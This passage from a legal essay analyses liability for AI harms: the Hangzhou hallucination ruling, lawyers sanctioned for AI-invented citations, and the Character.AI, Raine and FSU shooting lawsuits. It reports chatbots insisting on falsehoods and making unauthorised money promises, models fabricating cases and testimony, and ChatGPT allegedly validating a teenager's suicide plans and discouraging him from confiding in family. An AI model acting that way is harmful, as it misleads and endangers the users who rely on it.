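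The second case came from China. A man named Liang asked a general chat assistant about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, the assistant insisted that it was right, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed the model and ran the assistant.

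The court dismissed Liang's claim, and neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court found that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make legal commitments and this one was not acting as the company's agent, representative or messenger. It also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on a generated promise as the company's word.

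The court then chose a fault test over strict product liability. It classified the assistant as a service, reasoning that its output has no stable quality that anyone could inspect, and feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. The EU's new directive instead treats software as a product subject to strict liability, but it would not have helped Liang either, because he suffered no injury.

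Under the Hangzhou test, a company's duty of care has three parts:

- It must screen strictly for illegal and harmful content. For answers that are merely inaccurate, it must take effective measures to improve accuracy but does not have to guarantee it.
- It must tell users prominently that the content is AI-generated and may be wrong, and add specific warnings when a professional question concerns someone's safety or property.
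- It must use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry, and stronger ones in areas such as health care, counselling and emotional companionship.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the interface. It had also completed the required security filings and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. Liang had suffered no actual harm. Sixth Tone reports that users in such cases must prove both fault and harm.

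Under the third part of the test, no company is at fault if every company's assistant invents campuses at about the same rate, because each meets the industry standard. Companies therefore have a reason to keep up with their competitors but little reason to do better.

### What an accuracy warning can achieve

Companies relied on users' scepticism in four of these cases, with different results.

| Case | What the company relied on | What the claimant wanted | Did it help? |
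|---|---|---|---|
| Hamm | General knowledge that chatbots make mistakes | An order to stop, and costs | No |
| Munich | Links to sources, and general knowledge that AI makes mistakes | An order to stop | No |
| Walters | Repeated warnings and a reader who disbelieved the answer | Damages | Yes |
| Hangzhou | Prominent notices | Damages | Yes |

The two German claimants wanted false statements stopped, which did not depend on whether the company was at fault. Walters and Liang wanted money and had to show fault. Warnings matter more in cases like theirs because they are good evidence of care. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that German courts ignore warnings and other courts respect them.

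Neither case won by an AI company involved someone who read a warning, believed the answer anyway and lost money, since Riehl did not believe what he read and Liang lost nothing. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, but the ruling in his case did not depend on a warning. None of these rulings would settle whether Ines could still recover her 4,000 euros if her bank displayed "AI can make mistakes" under its chatbot.

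The courts also disagree about how far people rely on what AI tells them. The Hangzhou court thought that users could not reasonably take an AI-generated promise as the company's commitment. The Hamm court found that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and remarked that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if its customers distrusted it. The Hamm judges relied on general experience and cited no survey. Their remark about Aesthetify is the stronger point, because a company that invites customers to use a chatbot wants them to act on its answers.

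A general notice also does little to help the reader judge which statements to doubt. It applied equally to the bank's opening hours and its refund rules, so Ines could not tell from it which sentence might be wrong. A link to the bank's actual transfer rules would have taken little effort to add and would have made checking easy.

### Invented citations in court filings

AI models also invent court decisions, with names and dates, and people cite them to judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after two lawyers did this. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's finding that the lawyers acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. Their conduct after the error therefore mattered as well as the error itself.

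Courts have continued to penalize lawyers who file false material generated by AI. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose filing in a murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations, then ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Ending the case may hurt the client more than the lawyer, although the client probably never saw the citations.

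When several lawyers work on one filing, judges have to divide responsibility among them too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the document at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors anyway.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions from around the world. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. On 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving lawyers and 885 involving people who represented themselves. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025,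 and there were another 361 in 2026 by October.

These figures do not show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors go undetected. They also include many warnings. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers.

The database rarely names the makers of the tools. In 466 of those 587 entries, or about 79%, it lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". A judge deciding whether to punish the filer has little need to know which model generated the fake case. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, has a field for the developer and lists law firms as deployers.

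Using a specialist product does not shift responsibility to its vendor. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal research assistant that Westlaw sells, and the appeal court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although they retrieve real documents before answering. A second AI tool is therefore a poor check on the first, and a lawyer has to read the cited decision.

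Under the EU's AI Act, a lawyer who uses an assistant to draft a client's brief would probably be a deployer. A tenant who uses the same assistant to fight her own eviction would probably fall under the exclusion for private use and have no role. Neither would have a duty under the Act to check the citations, since a party's legal research is not normally a high-risk use. Courts can hold both responsible under their own rules, which apply to anyone who files a document.

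### Answering for a statement presented as one's own

The airline, the clinic, Google and the lawyers all presented generated text to others as their own. A general rule could be that whoever presents a statement as their own is responsible for it, whatever tool produced it.

In *AI and Liability*, an essay with Nathan Sanders, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents act for the person or organisation that deploys them and that the law should treat them accordingly. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software.

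The argument about incentives is persuasive, but the comparison with a human agent is less useful. The Hangzhou court expressly refused to treat the assistant as the company's agent. The Canadian tribunal and the Hamm court held companies responsible without the comparison, by treating the chatbot as part of a website or as a technical tool. The word "deploys" also becomes ambiguous when assistants act for consumers. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility if its planned shopping agent buys something the customer did not want. On one reading, the customer is the deployer because she sent the agent to shop, so she must pay for its mistake.

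He also estimates that Google produces 16,000 false summaries a second, by applying an error rate of 10% to more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate is too high because many searches produce no summary. Even a tenth of that number would be far too many for people to check individually, which strengthens the case for making Google improve the system.

A rule about presentation works well for Moffatt because the airline, like Ines's bank, was the party that could prevent the error most easily. Correcting its chatbot would take far less effort than having every passenger check the answers. Checking is also hard for passengers because they cannot see the airline's internal rules, and some have just lost a relative.

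Lawyers, by contrast, have access to legal databases, and clients pay them for their judgment. They should read a decision before relying on it, so checking that it exists adds almost no work. The model's developer could prevent many false citations at once by improving the model, but until it does, the lawyer is the last person who can easily catch the error.

People who represent themselves have the same duty as lawyers to check the authorities they cite, but fewer resources for doing so. They may have no legal database, and may not know that an assistant can invent a case with a convincing name. The rule still makes sense for them, because otherwise the judge and the opposing party would have to do the checking. But their limited resources are a good reason to give them milder penalties and to tell them what to check before they file. UNC Law Library describes a change to one state's court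 rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist. A court could add a sentence to that effect to its filing form at very little cost.

The rule gives the least guidance on general assistants. OpenAI did not present the accusation against Walters as a fact it had established, and Riehl did not repeat it. If he had published it, he would have been the obvious person to sue. As long as the answer stays in one conversation, the question is how much care the company took, and the American and Chinese courts both ruled for the company on that question.

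### Prevention, knowledge, redress and gaps

Some parties were better placed than others to prevent the harm. Air Canada and Aesthetify could have given their chatbots facts they already had. Google could have checked its overview against the linked pages, at the latest when the publishers complained. OpenAI and the company in Hangzhou could make false answers rarer but could not check every answer. Anyone who cited an invented case could have looked for it, though this was much easier for the lawyers.

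On *who knew or could have known*, the airline and the clinic knew the facts, and Google knew from February that the publishers disputed its text. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT invents things, but there is no sign that it knew about the accusation against Walters. The lawyers in *Mata* avoided finding out, and the court punished them partly for that.

Moffatt, the patients and the publishers each faced a named company that could be sued in a local court. In Hamm, no injured patient had to come forward, because a consumer association could sue. Walters and Liang could also take the AI companies to court, but got nothing from them. Marta, who never read the chatbot's answer, would have more trouble than Moffatt, because his claim depended on his having relied on what a chatbot told him.

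*No one is assigned the necessary duty of reporting errors to the model's maker.* Aesthetify blocked one word in its own chatbot, the Munich order covers particular claims about two publishers, and a fined lawyer corrects one brief. None of these rulings required anyone to report the error to the maker of an outside model, and the AI Act doesn't require this of companies that run ordinary assistants, so the same model can keep inventing qualifications for another clinic's doctors.

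## The Character.AI lawsuit and Google's part in it

In the disputes over false answers, claimants sued the company whose name was on the product, and courts seldom had to consider who had supplied the technology behind it. Megan Garcia sued both the product company and the technology supplier after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent about ten months using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The defendants were Character Technologies, which ran the app; its two founders; and Google. They agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could establish whether any of them had contributed to his death.

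### Garcia's allegations

The main court document is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order in which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether to dismiss the lawsuit. At that stage, an American judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether they support a plausible claim. The facts in the order are therefore Garcia's allegations, which no court has tested.

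Garcia's account begins at Google, where Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into such a model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched Character.AI about a year later. In May 2023, Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

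Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. Shortly before he died, he exchanged messages with one of the characters.

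Garcia's claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The deceptive practices claim was based on characters insisting that they were real people. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law and that it was directed at Sewell rather than Garcia, his mother, who was not present.

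### When an app counts as a product

Strict product liability in Florida applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. One court rejected a product liability claim by a mother who alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

Conway separated what the characters said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia objected to content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but also to the company's failure to check users' ages, the lack of any way for users to report problems or exclude indecent material, and the programming of characters to stutter and appear to be typing. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design choices. In her view, the harmful conversations were "only possible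 because of the alleged design defects". She drew on a Florida trial court's ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a case where the injured person blamed the app for distracting a driver.

The distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing any character's words. It is harder to apply to a character's hesitation, which is both a design choice and part of the text. At trial, Garcia would also have had to prove that a better design would have prevented the death. An age check alone might not have done so, because Sewell was old enough for the app's rating. The company would also have needed to raise the minimum age or restrict what a 14-year-old could do.

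One trial judge, assuming the alleged facts were true, allowed some claims about one app to proceed as product liability claims. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates that ruling. American law still has no general rule, like the EU's, that software is a product.

On negligence, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they were in a position to control. She rejected the idea that the companies had taken Sewell into their custody or control, as a hospital does with a patient.

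### The free-speech defence

The defendants argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, because the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it was barred from serving.

But the defendants also had to show that the output of a language model is speech. They compared the characters to those in video games, and conversations with them to conversations on social media, both of which the Constitution protects. Conway replied that they had not explained how the characters resembled either. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas, and social media feeds because a platform expresses something by choosing which posts to carry. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's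 question about whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves such choices to an AI tool.

At that stage, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. This is narrower than a ruling that chatbots have no constitutional protection, and the company could have raised the defence again with evidence of how its staff shaped the characters. A spokesperson similarly said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the court was not ready to rule on all of the company's arguments.

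### Google as a component manufacturer

Garcia did not need to show that Google ran the app. Under Florida law, the manufacturer of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The manufacturer substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

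EU law has a comparable rule for defective components. Google replied that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in the app or shown that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a Google spokesperson said the companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

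Conway accepted part of Google's argument, agreeing that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. She alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to give its words too much meaning. Together, these allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

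Proving Garcia's allegations would have been much harder. She would have needed evidence that particular code, model weights or other technology had passed from Google to Character.AI. The founders might instead have taken only their expertise and built a new model. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Character.AI was developed in Google and then spun out, but Garcia had alleged this only "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge.

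The cloud services are the weakest part of the theory. Conway herself cited a case in which a court found that a company had not substantially participated in integrating car seats, even though it had designed them with the car maker. If renting out computers were enough, cloud companies could count as component manufacturers for much of the AI industry, although they usually have no say in how their customers' products behave. Garcia's case against Google was stronger on the model.

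Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. This claim required her to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it; carelessness would not be enough. Conway found it plausible that Google knew, because its own employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA. She also found that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, whereas in a Supreme Court case about terrorist propaganda, Twitter had offered the same service to everyone.

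A jury might have been less convinced about what Google knew, because knowing in 2021 that LaMDA carried risks is different from knowing in 2023 that another company's app was unsafe for children. Google's refusal to release LaMDA supports both sides, since it suggests that Google understood the danger and that it acted with care. Treating internal safety research as evidence of guilty knowledge could also lead companies to do less of it.

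The founders also objected that a Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia argued that Character Technologies was their "alter ego", a company so under their control that the court could treat its acts as theirs. Conway gave her time to gather evidence and let the founders raise the objection again after 90 days.

Apple and Google both offered Character.AI in their app stores. Apple was not a defendant, and Conway's reasoning about Google concerned the company's technology and services, not its app store.

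### The settlement

On 7 January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the agreement included both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

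Dawn reports that the parties did not disclose the settlement terms, so outsiders cannot tell what each defendant agreed to pay or whether Google contributed. Google may have settled because it thought it would lose, or because a trial over a child's death would have been expensive and embarrassing even if it won. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them. Once both sides had presented evidence, they would still have to decide whether a supplier like Google is liable.

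### The author of a character

Users of Character.AI can create a character by entering a name, a description and a definition, and then keep it private or share it. Garcia alleged that these custom characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Judge Conway did not determine who had written the *Game of Thrones* characters.

The author's description of a character serves much the same purpose as the system instructions Ines's bank wrote for its chatbot. But the bank could also test its chatbot, add filters and take it offline. A teenager who writes a fictional queen for other people to talk to controls little beyond the description. The company decides which model generates the queen's replies, what the filters block and whether children can talk to her.

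The table applies the definitions in the AI Incident Database and the EU AI Act to Garcia's account. The AI Act did not govern events in Florida, so its column shows who would hold each role if a company offered the same app in the EU today.

| Party | Alleged or possible part | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | Trained the model and ran the app | Developer and deployer | Provider of the model and the system |
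| Founders | Wrote much of the model and directed the company | Possibly developers | None; the company is the provider |
| Google | Supplied technology and computing | Developer, if it "supplied" the technology | Probably none |
| App stores | Offered the app for download | Probably none | Possibly distributors |
| Author of a character | Wrote the description | Probably a deployer | None, if acting privately |
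| Sewell | Talked to the characters | Harmed party; read literally, also a deployer | None |

In the database, "deployer" fits a shared character's author better than "developer", because the author mainly uses a system that someone else built, as the makers of deepfakes do. An editor could still choose "developer", on the theory that the character is part of the technology and its author "materially produced" it. Either label would put a hobbyist in the same field as the company that ran the whole app. An editor could also list Google as an alleged developer on the basis of the lawsuit alone, but the settlement would not establish whether that label was right, and readers might mistake the label for a finding.

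The AI Act has the opposite problem. Someone who shares a character for fun on another company's app is not a deployer and is unlikely to be a provider. A life coach who published the same text to attract clients would be acting professionally and could be a deployer.

An ordinary author of a character is best described as a user whose writing affects other users. A court could still hold an author at fault for deliberately writing a character to encourage self-harm, whatever the author's role is called. Authorship could also have complicated the free-speech defence, because writing a character involves the kind of human choice that Barrett had in mind, even if the model's later replies are not the author's speech.

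### Kentucky's lawsuit and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders, but not Google, in a complaint dated 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users, collected children's data without parental consent and relied on whatever birthdate a user entered. The state is seeking a court order against these practices and $2,000 for each wilful violation.

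Kentucky blames the company, not the characters' authors, for characters modelled on children's programmes such as *Bluey* and for chatbots that called themselves therapists. This is sensible because the company can remove any character from its app. The claims concern marketing and data more than the cause of one death, so Kentucky may avoid some of the questions of proof that Garcia faced. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny described the complaint in December.

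Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were only part of the trouble, since Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8–9 million a month by August.

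To save money, Character.AI had stopped developing its own models and begun retraining ones whose weights other companies had published. Under the AI Act, it would probably still be the provider of the system but no longer of the model. A future plaintiff would find it harder to sue the model's supplier, because a company that only publishes its model has not participated in integrating it into the app. Under Florida law, the plaintiff would therefore have to prove that the model itself was defective.

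The bankruptcy raises the question of who inherits the operator's duties. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Someone harmed before such a sale would normally have to seek a share of the proceeds instead of suing the new owner. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app by bidding over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

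Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale terms. They argued that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats, and that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards required by consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. Character Technologies later said that the buyer would not receive any accounts of users under 18. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) had warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. In the states' view, whoever operates the app must protect its users, even if another company built it.

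### Who could act, who knew and who can still pay

Character Technologies had the most power to prevent harm because it controlled the model, the filters and children's access. In October 2025, it announced it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18, a step it could have taken before Sewell signed up. Google could have withheld its technology or computing, but there is no finding that it could change the app. Sewell's parents sought help and took away his phone without knowing what the app was doing.

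The founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, so they almost certainly knew that people might become attached to such a model. If Garcia's account is right, Google knew about that risk too. It has not been proven that either company knew this app was endangering children. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, so a warning to parents would have been more useful here than a notice to a child who already believed in the character.

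Garcia could reach a settlement with the operator, its founders and Google. A family with an unpaid claim now faces a bankrupt operator, so whether it is fully compensated could depend on Google's liability. The person who created a character would be a poor substitute because they would be hard to identify and probably unable to pay.

The AI Act would not assign anyone the duty to check a character before a child can talk to it. A private individual who wrote a character would have no role under the Act. The operator of an ordinary chat app would have to tell users that they were talking to AI, but would have no specific duty to review each character. Google, as a supplier of technology and computing, would probably have no duty at all.

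## The lawsuits over ChatGPT's part in a suicide and a mass shooting

Garcia had to argue about which company supplied the technology behind Character.AI. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the assistant, so the people suing it don't face that question. OpenAI instead blames the user. In one case, the user was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide. In two other cases over a shooting, the victims had not taken part in the conversations at issue.

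### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework help in September 2024, according to Tuquero (2025). By January 2025 he was allegedly telling it about suicidal thoughts, and he died on 11 April. That August his parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

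The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's thoughts of suicide, helped him plan it and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family. They blame the product's design, which they say encouraged dependence. In an amended complaint, they also alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before he died.

The Raines also claim that OpenAI had the information it needed to act. According to the complaint, the company's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports that flags on his account increased tenfold. The Raines can argue that OpenAI should have responded to the messages without showing that an employee read them.

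OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, and said the assistant had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

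Outsiders cannot yet judge whose account of the conversations is fairer, because OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company said the Raines had quoted selected passages that needed more context.

In early 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order covers the Raines' suit (Superior Court of California, 2026). At a hearing in July, lawyers said the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. The judge was only starting to plan how to handle them, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge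 maps path forward* (2026).

### The misuse defence, premise by premise

OpenAI's argument about its terms is a version of the misuse defence. It excuses the company completely only if the terms forbade the use, the user knew that, the breach caused the harm, and the company could not reasonably have prevented it.

OpenAI's terms forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm, but it is unclear whether telling an assistant about suicidal thoughts counts. If it does, a person who writes to ChatGPT for comfort breaks the terms with the first message. OpenAI expected such messages, because it designed ChatGPT to respond to them by suggesting where to find help. It cannot easily cite ChatGPT's 100 suggestions to Adam as evidence of care while treating the conversations that prompted them as unauthorised. OpenAI has a better argument under the rule against bypassing safeguards, provided the transcripts show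 that Adam bypassed them deliberately.

The age rule is awkward for OpenAI too. Eight states that sued the company in October 2026 allege that its 12+ and 13+ age ratings for the app helped create a false impression of safety. A company that presents its app as suitable for 13-year-olds should expect some of them to sign up without asking their parents, even though a rating is not parental consent.

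The second premise, that the user knew the rules, is weak for almost everyone, since few people read terms of use. It is weaker still for minors, who can usually cancel a contract under California law. American courts also generally judge a child's carelessness by what they would expect of a child of the same age and experience. A distressed person may know a rule and still be unable to follow it, so a rule that depends on compliance is a poor safeguard for suicidal teenagers.

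Adam's parents are suing partly on behalf of his estate, which takes over claims he could have brought himself, and partly for their own loss. Being his parents does not mean they agreed to ChatGPT's terms, but OpenAI can still argue that Adam's conduct contributed to his death, which could reduce what they receive.

For the third premise, OpenAI has to show that the breach caused the death, which requires that following the rule would have prevented it. If Adam's parents had consented to his using ChatGPT for homework, he would have complied with the age rule, and ChatGPT could still have given him the same answers. The self-harm rule is more closely connected to the death, because a user who followed it would never have had the conversations. But if those conversations caused his death, ChatGPT's responses were probably part of the cause.

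This creates some tension with OpenAI's other argument, that earlier risk factors explain the death and ChatGPT did not cause it, though a defendant may plead both in the alternative. The argument about risk factors is more serious because it would defeat the claim whatever the terms said. However, showing that Adam was already vulnerable would not be enough. Under California law, a cause must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one, and suicide safeguards are meant to protect vulnerable users.

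The fourth premise matters most. The Raines say OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. After they sued, the company announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and alert parents if the teenager may be in distress. American courts usually don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier carelessness, but these controls suggest it was technically possible to warn parents.

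The best choice for an assistant is still not obvious. Ending every conversation about suicide could leave a frightened person alone, and an alert could endanger a child whose parents are violent. OpenAI can reasonably say that no response was perfect, but the Raines only have to show that a reasonably better one existed.

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That is hard to show when the maker's own terms ban the use, because the ban shows that the maker had thought of it.

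OpenAI could answer that car makers also know some people drive drunk, yet they do not pay for every drunk driver's crash. The comparison is fair, and it shows that foreseeability alone cannot settle these cases. But a car maker normally cannot tell that a particular driver is drunk or intervene, while the company running an assistant processes every message and generates every reply. The more of the conversation the company can see and control, the less it can rely on a rule that it left the user to enforce.

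The defence that a user broke the company's terms is strongest against an adult who defeats the safeguards to hurt someone, but that adult's victim has usually not agreed to any terms. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who used ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a suit in state court concerns her death and a suit in federal court concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it. If Soelberg broke OpenAI's terms, the company could use that against his estate, but the same defence would make little sense against his mother's estate.

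### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University and wounded six other people. The accused, a student who was then 20, has pleaded not guilty. The victims were bystanders, and none of the claims against OpenAI depends on their having used ChatGPT.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, alleging that the accused discussed his plans with ChatGPT before the attack. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. An injured woman brought a separate suit, according to Mealey's *Injured Woman Claims ChatGPT Helped Plan Florida State Shooting*.

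Families blame other organisations as well as OpenAI. Campus Security Today (2026) reports claims that the university alerted students too slowly and that the local sheriff's office was negligent. The gunman reportedly used a service weapon belonging to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. If so, securing the weapon would have been simpler than detecting his intentions from his conversations with ChatGPT.

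On 9 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation into ChatGPT (Caputo, 2026, *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting*). Less than two weeks later, he opened a criminal investigation. He said prosecutors had told him that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, they would be charging that person with murder. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" (Michigan Public, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*). She said the company had given police information about the account after the shooting.

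Prosecutors were considering whether OpenAI had aided and abetted the crime, according to the South China Morning Post's *Florida investigating ChatGPT role in mass shooting at university*. The main difficulty with that theory, which Uthmeier's comparison obscures, is that under Florida law a helper is guilty of another person's crime only if he intended it to happen. Prosecutors can infer a human adviser's intent from what he knew and said, but ChatGPT's words do not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or even knew about the conversation.

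The state's civil case does not require that intent. On 1 June, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and sought to hold Altman personally liable. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the case as a consumer protection suit with ten counts. In September, Uthmeier asked the court to prevent further development by OpenAI, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

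OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the private suits. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect the company. Judge Conway left the First Amendment question open in the Character.AI case.

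### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

A deliberate crime by one person often ends the liability of another who was careless earlier. Lawyers call the crime an intervening act, and a superseding cause if it ends that liability. According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, the careless party normally escapes liability even if it gave the criminal an opportunity. But the crime does not end its liability if it realised, or should have realised, that someone might use the opportunity to commit such a crime, or if the danger of that crime is what made its conduct careless.

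A landlord who ignores a broken front door after three burglaries cannot escape liability for a tenant's loss by blaming the fourth burglar, since keeping burglars out was the reason to repair the door. But a shop that sells an ordinary kitchen knife to an ordinary customer is not liable if he stabs someone, because the shop has done nothing careless.

Joshi has to argue that OpenAI resembles the landlord, and OpenAI that it resembles the shop. OpenAI's best argument is that people ask about past shootings, firearms and crowded places for many innocent reasons, and could find much of the same information in a library. Joshi's best argument is that ChatGPT, unlike a library, can hold a long conversation in which one person's questions gradually reveal a plan. If the transcripts show such a pattern, the crime was the danger that a monitoring system should have caught, and the gunman's guilt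 would not by itself excuse OpenAI.

Joshi must also show that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. American law does not generally require anyone to control a stranger's behaviour. Conway found a duty under Florida law because Character Technologies had created a foreseeable risk that it could control, but the person harmed in that case was a user. A court would have to extend that reasoning to everyone a user might attack. Even then, Joshi would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without ChatGPT's answers, or that a warning would have stopped it.

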